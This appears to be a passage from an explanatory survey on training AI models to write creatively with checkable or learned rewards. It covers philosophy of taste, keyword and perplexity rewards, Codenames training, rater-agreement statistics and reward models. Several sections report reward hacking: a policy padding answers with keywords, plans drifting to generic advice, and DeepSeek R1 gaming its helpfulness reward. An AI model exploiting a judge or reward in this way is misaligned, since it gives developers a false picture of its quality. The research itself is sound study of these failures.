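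His evidence that expertise can be real comes from a story in *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The story supports the idea that a verdict on quality can be correct, which weakens the claim that quality depends on readers. The key at the bottom of the barrel is also an independent check, which creative writing lacks as a training task. Hume pointed out that the two men would have tasted just as well if nobody had emptied the barrel, but they would have found it much harder to prove. He hoped that agreed principles and admired models could provide such a check in criticism, but someone still has to judge whether a principle applies to a particular work.

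Critics of this kind would also be far too slow. Hume thought they were rare and needed to read an important work more than once. A developer could collect a limited number of expert verdicts and train a model to predict them, but that would be a reward model, not a direct check.

Hume's other standard is whether a work keeps pleasing readers over time. He wrote that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but later and foreign readers see the faults. Homer, by contrast, had pleased people for two thousand years. Hume also noticed that a florid kind of beauty pleases at first but soon palls. A reward based on first impressions would encourage this florid writing.

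Lasting admiration is probably the hardest proxy to exploit, because no one can test a policy's drafts on readers two centuries from now. That also makes it useless as a training signal. Experts can judge the drafts now, but they can be wrong even when they are confident. Hume's second example of an obviously unequal pair, after Milton and Ogilby, was the essayist Joseph Addison and John Bunyan, with Bunyan as the inferior. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic and is far more widely read than Addison's essays.

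Hume observed that philosophical and scientific theories kept replacing one another, while Virgil's reputation held steady. Agreement about poetry can therefore outlast agreement about physics. But RLVR relies on checks that return a result within seconds or minutes, which is possible for a mathematical answer but not for a poem's reputation.

### Faults that a program can find

Some flaws in a story are matters of fact. If a character's car burns in the first chapter and she drives it in the third, that is a continuity error. A language model could extract the dates, places and possessions from a draft, and a program could compare them. Spelling mistakes and accidental changes of tense are even easier to detect.

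Sibley accepted that plain features can rule out an aesthetic description, though they can't guarantee one. For example, a painting that consists only of a few pale bars on a pale background cannot be garish. By the same reasoning, a program that checks for faults could reject some bad drafts, even if it couldn't identify the good ones.

Such a check has to allow for deliberate exceptions, such as a narrator who contradicts himself because he is lying. It would also miss most of what separates a good story from a mediocre one. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from Reddit to see why one story in each pair had won more votes. The winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. Many of the losers felt dry and some were confusing, but they were not typically ungrammatical or incoherent. Hume similarly observed that the Italian poet Ariosto charms readers with his invention and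 clear expression, even though his stories lack coherence.

Rewarding a low count of faults would also encourage caution, because a story with no dates, few characters and hardly any events has few details that could contradict each other. Developers could still use the count as a filter, giving no reward to drafts with serious errors and comparing the rest by some other method. Once nearly every draft passed, the filter would rarely affect the policy.

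### Elegance in proofs and readability in code

Mathematics and programming also have qualities that no checker measures. One way to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is to add them one at a time. Another is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both methods give 5,050 and earn the same accuracy reward, although most mathematicians would call the second more elegant. Sibley lists "elegant" among the words that people use mainly to express aesthetic judgements, so his argument applies to proofs as much as to poems.

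Code also has some qualities that a program can check and others that it can't. Code with meaningless variable names and tangled logic can pass every test. Software can enforce rules about line length and naming, but code can follow all of them and still be hard to understand, just as a poem can follow the rules of metre and still be bad.

Every field, including mathematics and writing, therefore has some qualities that a program can check and some that it can't, but fields differ in how much of a work's value depends on the checkable ones. A clumsy proof still establishes its theorem, and unreadable code can still do its job, though it will be hard to change. A program can check a sonnet's metre, but a sonnet with no other merit offers a reader almost nothing.

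The proportion of quality that a program can check also varies within each field. In mathematics, a program can't determine which theorems are worth proving. In writing, a program can easily confirm that a palindrome reads the same in both directions, and much of the pleasure of a long palindrome comes from that property.

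## Checkable substitutes for judging creative work

No program can reliably grade a story, so some researchers train models on a related task that a program can grade, hoping the models will also become better writers. These substitutes still depend on judgements about writing, which people or other language models make before training, when they choose the texts, labels or rules that the program will use.

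| Substitute | What earns the reward | Part of creative quality it captures | Where the judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint checks | a text that follows stated rules | obedience to the brief | writing the rules |
| Reference texts | keywords and layout like those of a good answer | expected content and some of the form | choosing the references |
| Next-chapter prediction | a plan that makes a published chapter easier to predict | fit with the story so far | choosing the books |
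| Multiple choice | picking the response labelled as better | recognising quality, not producing it | labelling the pairs |
| Codenames | a one-word clue that another player understands | linking separate ideas | choosing the game and the player |

### Length, rhyme and required content

The simplest approach is to check whether a draft meets the user's explicit requirements. If the user asks for a 500-word ghost story set in Lisbon, a program could accept any draft of 450 to 550 words that contains "ghost" and "Lisbon". A policy trained only on this reward could write one sentence about a ghost in Lisbon and fill the rest with padding. The program would also reject a good ghost story that never uses the word "ghost".

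Rhyme is harder to check because spelling is a poor guide to sound. "Though" rhymes with "snow" but not with "cough". A program can look up each word in a pronunciation dictionary and compare the sounds from the last stressed vowel onwards. It will have trouble with invented names, and with words such as "again", which rhymes with "rain" in some accents and "pen" in others.

A program can often check only part of the content a prompt requires. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, tested models on a benchmark that asks for 1,000-word stories with specified details, such as a gladiator's favourite weapon and what it means to the gladiator. A program can search for "sword" or "trident", but someone has to read the story to find out whether the weapon means anything to the gladiator, so the benchmark uses an AI judge.

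Meeting the constraints shows that a model can follow a brief, which users care about. But a reward based on the share of constraints met can't distinguish between drafts that meet them all. Such checks may be more useful alongside another reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* added checks on features such as sentence length and semicolons to an AI judge's reward. The checks made a model's prose more like human writing in those respects without lowering the judge's scores.

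### Keywords and layout from reference texts

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, generate the constraints automatically from good answers to the same prompt. Their method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). A language model lists the key points that an answer should cover, then picks out short keywords for each point from a reference answer. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds these keywords in the policy's response and scores each key point:

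content score = longest keyword sequence shared in the same order / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the reference uses the keywords "letter", "lamp", "storm" and "boat" in that order, and a response uses "lamp", "letter" and "storm". The longest shared sequence has two words, such as "letter" and "storm", so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Repeated keywords count towards the length of the response's list, so a response that went through all four keywords three times would score only 4/12, or 0.33.

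The language model also writes short programs that check whether a response resembles the reference in length, number of paragraphs and use of headings or lists. The reward is the average of the content and style scores. Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt and took the best match for each key point.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on 10,000 prompts with several versions of the reward. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of general requests.

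| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 |
| Style checks and the share of keywords present, in any order | 17.8 |
| Style checks only | 18.1 |
| Overlap with the reference's exact wording | 23.8 |
| Ordered keywords only | 28.3 |
| Trained reward model | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 reference answers, with no reward | 30.5 |
| Ordered keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | 31.1 |

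The third row shows reward hacking. When any mention of a keyword earned credit, the model wrote very long answers to fit in more keywords. Scoring the order and penalising repetition prevented this. The full method added less than 1% to the time of each training step, compared with about 8% for the reward model.

These results are weak evidence about fiction, because none of the five benchmarks is devoted to creative writing. Nearly every good answer to a factual question must mention certain points, but a story prompt has few such points, so a reward based on keywords from one good story would penalise a very different good story. Using three references would help only if one of them were similar to the story being scored. A policy that optimised only this reward could write poor stories that have the expected words in the expected order and paragraphs of the expected length.

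People made few of the judgements in this experiment. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the reference answers and style checks and chose the keywords, so the reward measured how well an answer met standards that GPT-4o-mini had generated.

### Predicting a book's next chapter

A published book can serve as a reference without anyone choosing keywords. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model receives an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. For a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing."

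The policy reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then calculates the perplexity of the real next chapter with and without the plan:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan) × 100

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. This plan would earn 0.9.

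Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. The 22 training books supplied 1,004 chapters. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then had the frozen copy write chapters from the plans. People who worked in creative writing compared these chapters with others. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader would prefer the chapter based on the trained 7-billion-parameter model's plan.

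| Quality | Against a chapter written without a plan | Against a chapter from the untrained model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% |
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% |

The evidence that training improved the plans is weak, because each comparison used only 20 pairs of chapters. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The smaller model gained less, and readers preferred its untrained version for creativity and language. In early tests, readers almost always chose the real chapter over one written by a model.

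The reward, which was the improvement in perplexity, correlated only loosely with readers' preferences (0.33 across 60 comparisons). This may be partly because the reward measures how well a plan anticipates what the author did. A plan with a better twist than the author's would probably make the real chapter harder to predict and receive no reward. The program also needs the real chapter, so it can't score a plan for an unwritten book.

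A later paper showed what a policy may write when it optimises this reward. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that the model drifted towards generic advice, for example that the chapter should be interesting. Such advice can make almost any chapter slightly easier to predict. They therefore subtracted the improvement that the same plan produced on a random chapter from another book:

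reward = improvement on the real chapter − weight × improvement on the random chapter

With a weight of 1, advice that helped both chapters equally would earn no reward. The change made the plans more specific to their books. The ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans, a rough measure of variety, rose from 4.6% to 13.6%.

Other experiments with rewards of this kind have been less encouraging. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that made a reference answer more probable. Using the probability itself as the reward failed on long answers, because their probability is almost zero whatever the reasoning. For example, if a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

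Using the logarithm of the probability avoided this problem, but on long answers it worked only about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the references. The models also nearly stopped reasoning before they answered, and attempts to preserve the reasoning made performance worse. The long answers in these tests were mathematical proofs and responses to general instructions, so the results might differ for fiction.

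Poetry gave a similar result. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compared several ways of training on poems by experts, with GPT-5 as the judge. A 7-billion-parameter model beat the expert's poem 1.2% of the time before training, 3.9% after training with a likelihood reward and 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A poetry prompt leaves many more possibilities open than Gurung and Lapata's synopses did, so good reasoning may do little to make one particular poem more likely.

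The same model reached 25.0% when the researchers rewarded it for fooling a critic that was being trained at the same time to tell its poems from the experts'. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar critic with an AI judge and raised a model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. These critics are trained models, so using them means losing the fixed check that makes RLVR attractive.

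### Choosing the better of two responses

A program can check whether a model's choice between two stories matches a stored label, even though it can't judge which story is better. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, with one response in each pair marked as better. The model being trained is given the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about them and answers A or B. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

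A policy could maximise this reward without ever writing a story, and a random guess would succeed half the time. In early runs, the models' answers became very short. The researchers fixed this by adding a small set of ordinary prompts and scoring the models' responses with a trained reward model. This second reward had a weight of 0.1.

They compared the combined method with ordinary RLHF on Creative Writing v3, a benchmark scored by an AI judge.

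| Model | Before training | RLHF | Multiple choice plus a small amount of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.6 | 69.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.7 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 53.1 | 57.7 | 57.4 |

Only the first two are reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model must already reason well to benefit much, although three models are too few to establish this.

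The RLHF runs in the table used different prompts from the multiple-choice questions. When both methods used the same prompts, the first model scored 68.5 with multiple choice and 63.8 with RLHF, but RLHF scored slightly higher on a second creative-writing benchmark. Multiple-choice training on these prompts raised the model's writing score but lowered its accuracy on IF-Eval from 72.6% to 69.3%.

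Zhang and colleagues also trained the model directly on the same pairs, making the preferred responses more likely and the others less likely. This raised the writing score only to 58.3. They argue that the model learns more from comparing responses than from imitating the better ones. But the direct method did not include the extra reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiple-choice questions.

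The quality of the labels limits what this method can teach, and the labels may not concern creativity at all. One of the paper's example questions compares two responses to the claim that the September 11, 2001 attacks were an inside job, where the better response may simply be the more accurate one.

Some questions about stories have firmer answers. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata trained a 7-billion-parameter model to say whether a short story contained a plot hole. The stories came from a benchmark in which language models inserted the plot holes and people checked them. The model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 88.7% on a test set of about 60 stories.

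The model may have learned to notice signs of machine editing instead of following the plot, since a version that wrote only about eight tokens of reasoning per story still reached 85.5%. Even a model that reliably found plot holes might not avoid them in its own stories.

### Training on Codenames

Games also give a definite result. In the board game Codenames, one player gives a single-word clue that should lead teammates to several target words on the board and away from the others. Deshpande and colleagues give the example of "platform", which could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". They chose the game because it requires thinking of many possible links and settling on the one that fits, two skills that psychologists associate with creativity.

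They used a simplified version of the game to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the policy gives a clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that does not change during training, guesses the targets. A program then computes:

reward = share of targets guessed − share of other board words guessed − share of guesses not on the board

Suppose the board has three targets and four other words, and Gemini guesses two targets and one of the others. The reward is 2/3 − 1/4, or about 0.42. A response that breaks the format rules, for example by using a word on the board as the clue, gets −1. In half of the training examples, the policy guesses from a clue prepared in advance.

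The training boards may have made unoriginal clues work well. Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, supplied most of the roughly 1,000 topics, with a list of related words for each. The target words on most boards came from a single topic. For the targets "tide", "wave" and "salt", the obvious clue "ocean" would probably earn the full reward, and a more surprising clue would only risk confusing Gemini.

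Deshpande and colleagues tested the models on ten creativity benchmarks, which produced 23 measures, and on four reasoning benchmarks. The table shows selected scores before and after training.

| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity measures that improved, out of 23 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Different words in 100 lists of ten unrelated words | 20.1% → 10.1% | 15.8% → 10.6% | 25.9% → 28.3% |
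| Creativity of five-sentence stories | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Creativity of 1,000-word stories, out of 100 | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% → 56.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 80.0% → 66.7% |

The two smaller models mostly became better at reasoning but used a narrower range of words. The largest model became slightly more varied and worse at some reasoning tasks. Deshpande and colleagues speculate that the smaller models earned rewards by learning to solve easy boards precisely, while the largest could already solve those and gained more from exploring different associations.

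The evidence for this pattern is thin. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest model's 13.3-point drop equals four problems. The researchers also did not compare Codenames with another reward, and they acknowledge that some of the effect may come from reinforcement learning in general. That comparison matters because older Qwen models improved at mathematics even when Shao and colleagues gave them random rewards.

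The gains in actual story writing were small. On the longer stories, the largest model's score from an AI judge rose by only 0.6 points out of 100. That model also got worse at Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle that resembles Codenames and asks players to sort 16 words into four groups. It broke the one-group-per-word rule 17 times after training, compared with 7 before. The difference disappeared when the researchers turned off its reasoning, and they suggest that the model had started to overthink the puzzles.

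A policy that optimised only the Codenames reward would write single-word clues that suit Gemini's associations. The program counts the guesses exactly, but a clue's success depends on which language model does the guessing. A clue that people would find clever gets no reward if Gemini doesn't guess the intended words.

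## How far readers and AI judges agree about writing

The checkable substitutes for judging stories all rely on judgements someone made earlier. A more direct method is to have a human reader or an AI judge score each story and use that score as the reward. The score is useful only if it reflects more than one reader's mood or preferences, so researchers measure how far different readers agree.

### Correcting agreement for chance

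Two readers can agree often just because each gives the same answer to most stories. Suppose two editors read 100 stories and decide whether each ending works. Both say yes to 70 stories, both say no to 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with each editor saying yes to 10. They agree on 80% of the stories. But each editor says yes 80% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 68% of the stories by chance, both saying yes to 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both saying no to 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

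A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the editors, it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had said yes to only half of the stories, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

### Careless readers and different tastes

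Readers may disagree because one of them was tired or skipped a page, or because they like different things. Asking people to rate the same stories again a month later helps to tell these causes apart, since careless readers contradict themselves while readers with different tastes tend to repeat their ratings.

Averaging many ratings deals with carelessness, because random slips in opposite directions cancel out. If r is the average correlation between two readers' ratings, the reliability of the average of n readers is:

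reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Reliability estimates how closely a group's average would match that of another group of the same size and kind. If r is 0.2, the reliability is 0.71 for ten readers and 0.96 for a hundred.

Averaging scores does not resolve differences in taste. Suppose half of all readers give a story 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3. The average score from ten thousand readers will be very close to 6, which none of them gave, and the story will tie with one that everybody found passable. Asking more readers makes the average more precise, but the result still depends on which kinds of reader the developer asks.

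### Expert panels

The psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, published in 1982, measures creativity by the combined opinion of experts. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* lists its main rules. The judges have experience in the field, work independently and without a rubric, see the works in random order, and rate them against one another instead of against a fixed standard.

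Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) report in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* that expert panels typically reach reliabilities above 0.70, and often in the 0.90s. But in *Relationships among creativity indices*, agreement among five expert judges of haiku was so low (below 0.20, where 1 is perfect) that the researchers dropped their ratings. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, point to evidence that the reliability of the Consensual Assessment Technique depends on how it is carried out.

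The judges compare works only within a set, so their ratings can't show whether the best poem in a weak set is any good. This matters less for training with GRPO, which also uses only the differences in reward within a group.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

In *Art or Artifice*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked experts more specific questions. A group of eight writers, writing students and writing teachers proposed 126 measures of creativity, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the ending feels earned, and another is whether the story has a meaning beneath its surface. A story's score is the number of tests it passes. The researchers called the set the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, after an older test of creative thinking.

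They then recruited ten other experts to read 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models. The models had been given one-sentence plot summaries of the magazine stories and wrote stories of similar length. Three experts judged each story without knowing who wrote it. The magazine stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude 1.3, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5.

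The experts' kappa averaged 0.41 across the 14 tests. Combining each test's kappa with its overall pass rate gives a rough estimate of how often two experts gave the same answer.

| Test | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts form a coherent whole | 0.27 | 50% | 64% |
| The ending feels earned | 0.48 | 53% | 75% |
| The story has a meaning beneath its surface | 0.66 | 60% | 87% |

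Coherence sounds like the most objective of these qualities, yet the experts agreed about it least.

The experts agreed more on the total number of tests a story passed than on individual tests, with a correlation of 0.69 for the totals. Errors on individual tests partly cancel out in the total, and two experts can give the same total while objecting to different things. The choice of stories also made agreement easier, because experts who could do no more than tell a *New Yorker* story from the output of a 2023 language model would still have given similar totals. Training requires finer distinctions, because the stories in a GRPO group all come from the same policy and answer the same prompt.

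Expert reading is also expensive. Each expert received $80 for judging four stories, which took two hours or more. At $20 a story, having one expert judge each of the 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training would have cost about $106 million. Chakrabarty and colleagues also gave the tests to language models, which are now more than three years old, and found almost no correlation between the models' answers and the experts'.

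### Published poets and students

Ordinary readers cost less than experts, but they may prefer different work. Kaufman and colleagues had 205 students spend ten minutes each writing a haiku about science fiction. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity.

The student raters' combined scores had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83, but only because there were so many students. For panels of ten, the figures were 0.58 for students and 0.80 for poets. By the Spearman-Brown formula, these imply that the ratings of two typical students correlated at only about 0.12, compared with 0.29 for two poets.

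The students had a stable shared taste that was very different from the poets'. The two groups' average ratings correlated at just 0.22, which is too low for random errors to explain. Such errors limit the correlation between two averages to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is √(0.935 × 0.832), or 0.88. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.216 by 0.88 gives about 0.24, an estimate of the correlation without random errors.

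The poets' agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because under the consensual technique experts are the final authority and their judgments are not tested against anything else. These poets were also alumni of a poetry workshop, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same preferences.

Experts and other readers sometimes agree more closely. Researchers have found a correlation of 0.71 between expert and novice ratings of students' short stories. Kaufman and colleagues describe Amabile's early work on children's collages, in which artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' ratings and at 0.44 with psychologists' ratings. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) suggest that "quasi-experts", people with some experience in a field, may be a practical compromise.

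Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an experiment in which paid online workers, unlike English teachers, struggled to tell model-written stories from human ones. They also cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of such workers used language models to do their tasks, so a developer who pays for human opinions may receive some that come from an AI.

### LitBench and the meaning of 78%

Reddit votes are a cheap way to collect the opinions of many ordinary readers. Fein and colleagues used them to build LitBench, which has 43,827 pairs of human-written stories for training reward models and another 2,480 for testing judges. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, but one has clearly more votes. The judge has to pick that one, and a random guess is right half the time.

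| Judge | Agreement with votes | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained reward model | 78% | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.16 |

The best reward model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so training on votes made a small model better at this task than much larger judges. Those judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

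Written reasoning did not improve accuracy. One type of reward model picked the better story 78% of the time when it answered directly, but 72% of the time when it explained its choice first. An AI judge's stated reasons may also have little to do with its scores. Moëll found that DeepSeek R1 praised the vocabulary of famous passages but lowered its scores by only 0.4 points out of 10 on average when simpler words replaced it.

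Whether 78% is good depends on how often the votes themselves point to the wrong story. Suppose that for each pair there is one story that most readers would prefer if they read both. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the votes, then:

measured agreement = accuracy × (1 − vote error) + (1 − accuracy) × vote error

Here accuracy is how often the judge picks the story most readers would prefer, and vote error is how often the votes favour the other story. The table shows the accuracy that a measured agreement of 78% would imply.

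| Vote error | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 90% |
| 22% | 100% |

A mediocre judge or a perfect one could therefore score the same 78%. A test of how well people predict the votes would have helped distinguish these cases, but Fein and colleagues did not run one. The reward model was also trained on votes, so it may repeat errors in them, in which case its true accuracy would be lower than the figure in the table. When readers split 55 to 45 on a pair, even a judge that always sides with the majority will disagree with 45% of readers.

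Votes measure how many people liked a story enough to click on it. Voters did not have to read both stories, and a writer's reputation or the time of posting may have influenced the count. But the text also matters. Wit, dark humour and a protagonist's inner thoughts predicted that a story would win, while long passages of world-building predicted that it would lose. A simple model based on 32 such features picked the winner 61.2% of the time. These preferences are reasonable for short stories read online, but a literary editor might weigh the features differently.

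### Judging AI stories against human ones

LitBench contains only human writing, whereas a judge used in training scores text from a language model. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes both, in which the judge has to pick the best story in each of 1,133 sets of four. GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%, while several general-purpose reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A reward model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0%. Corrected for chance, GPT-4o's score is 0.55 and the trained reward model's is 0.67.

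Existing judges did much worse when a person had written the best story. One scoring method that used a language model found the best story in 94% of sets written entirely by AI, but in only 54% of sets where a human story was best.

How the researchers chose the winners may exaggerate this difference. In 509 sets, they presumed that the human story was best, asked annotators to confirm it, and dropped the sets where the annotators were unsure. In another 394, they started from a ranking by AI models and kept it when an annotator could not decide. People ranked the remaining 230 sets from scratch. The first two methods would make AI judges look more accurate on AI stories and more biased against human ones.

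*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) also found a bias towards AI text, without assuming in advance which stories were better. The study collected 100 stories from Reddit and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them, and Llama 3.3 70B did the same.

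| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People's ratings of the human and AI stories showed a statistically significant difference only on elaboration and authenticity, and both favoured the AI stories. Llama scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. These results differ greatly from the experts' verdict in 2023, but the models were much newer, the human stories came from Reddit instead of *The New Yorker*, and most of the readers were not experts.

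The experiment also compared how Llama and the readers ranked the human stories. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These low correlations are weaker evidence of disagreement than they appear, because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. If these readers agreed with one another no more than the students who rated haiku did, even a judge that perfectly matched the readers' average taste would reach a correlation of only about 0.48.

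A small number of ratings can't explain the preference for AI stories, since random errors would not favour one kind of author. Translation might explain part of it for the human readers. About 91% of these readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made them read more like AI text. The experiment tested only one judge, an older model weaker than the best models of 2026.

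A judge's general preference for AI text would do little direct harm in GRPO, because it would raise every score in a group equally. Identical scores are a bigger problem because they give GRPO no differences to learn from. Llama, for example, gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity.

In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) asked three AI models to score long stories from 1 to 10 on criteria from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. One gave a 10 in 93% of cases. The other two used more of the scale but agreed only weakly with each other, at 0.206 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

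### From fixed texts to optimisation

A judge can agree well with readers on a fixed set of stories and still be unsafe to use as a training reward. Suppose a judge gives its highest score to any story that ends with a character watching the sunrise, and one story in a thousand ends that way. LitBench's test pairs would contain about five such stories. Even if the judge got all five pairs wrong, its measured agreement would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. But once a model in training happened to write a sunrise ending, the judge would reward it, and the ending could spread to every story the model writes.

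A judge can also agree with readers less often when the stories change, before any training takes place. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and the worst. Paid readers preferred the story rated best only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be fairly easy to tell apart. This figure is not directly comparable with the 78%, because it counts individual readers' choices and because stories by the same model may be more alike. The same reward model was also tested on five other sets of writing, made up largely of AI text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

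Reward models can also rely on features that accompany good writing but don't make it good. Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model to prefer human stories to AI ones, but it scored below 30% on their benchmark, probably because it had learned surface differences between the two kinds of text. The final version did far better, but the stories it selected had more extreme variation in sentence length than the benchmark's own winners. They suggest that the model may use this variation as a sign of quality. If so, a policy could raise its reward by mixing very short and very long sentences.

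As with checkers for mathematics, the most dangerous errors are those that a policy can learn to trigger, and developers can't tell from a single agreement rate whether a judge makes them. They can look for such errors by asking people to compare the policy's newer stories with its older ones as training continues. If the judge's scores keep rising but readers stop preferring the newer stories, the policy has probably learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. But with 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so developers could easily miss a small change in readers' preferences.

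## Training writing models on judges and rubrics

An imperfect judge can improve a policy if training stops before the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers mainly train writing models with three kinds of learned reward: a score fitted to people's choices between pairs of texts, a judge that compares two texts and gives reasons, and a rubric that a judge scores item by item. Training on each has produced writing that readers preferred, but each has also given high rewards to bad writing.

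### Scores fitted to preference pairs

Most reward models in RLHF turn the difference between two texts' scores into the chance that a person prefers one to the other. The formula for this is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it comes from a 1952 method for ranking items by comparing them two at a time. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log(predicted chance of the choice the person made)

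Suppose the reward model scores one story 6 and another 5. It then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the person does, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores almost three times as hard in the opposite direction.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek tried to keep bias out of the labels used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order because AI judges often favour one position. The researchers averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

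These precautions do not stop a policy from finding other errors. Motwani and colleagues cite the classic study of this problem, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who used a large reward model in place of human readers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The scores the policies received from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law.

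DeepSeek encountered the same problem with R1, where the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. Because of this reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. Stopping early can preserve the initial gains, but developers need another measure of quality to know when to stop.

### A quality score with a check on the brief

A policy can also raise its quality score by ignoring the user's instructions. *RLMR*, by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan of no more than 15 words. A slogan that broke the rules scored 9.0 for quality, and one that followed them scored 8.9.

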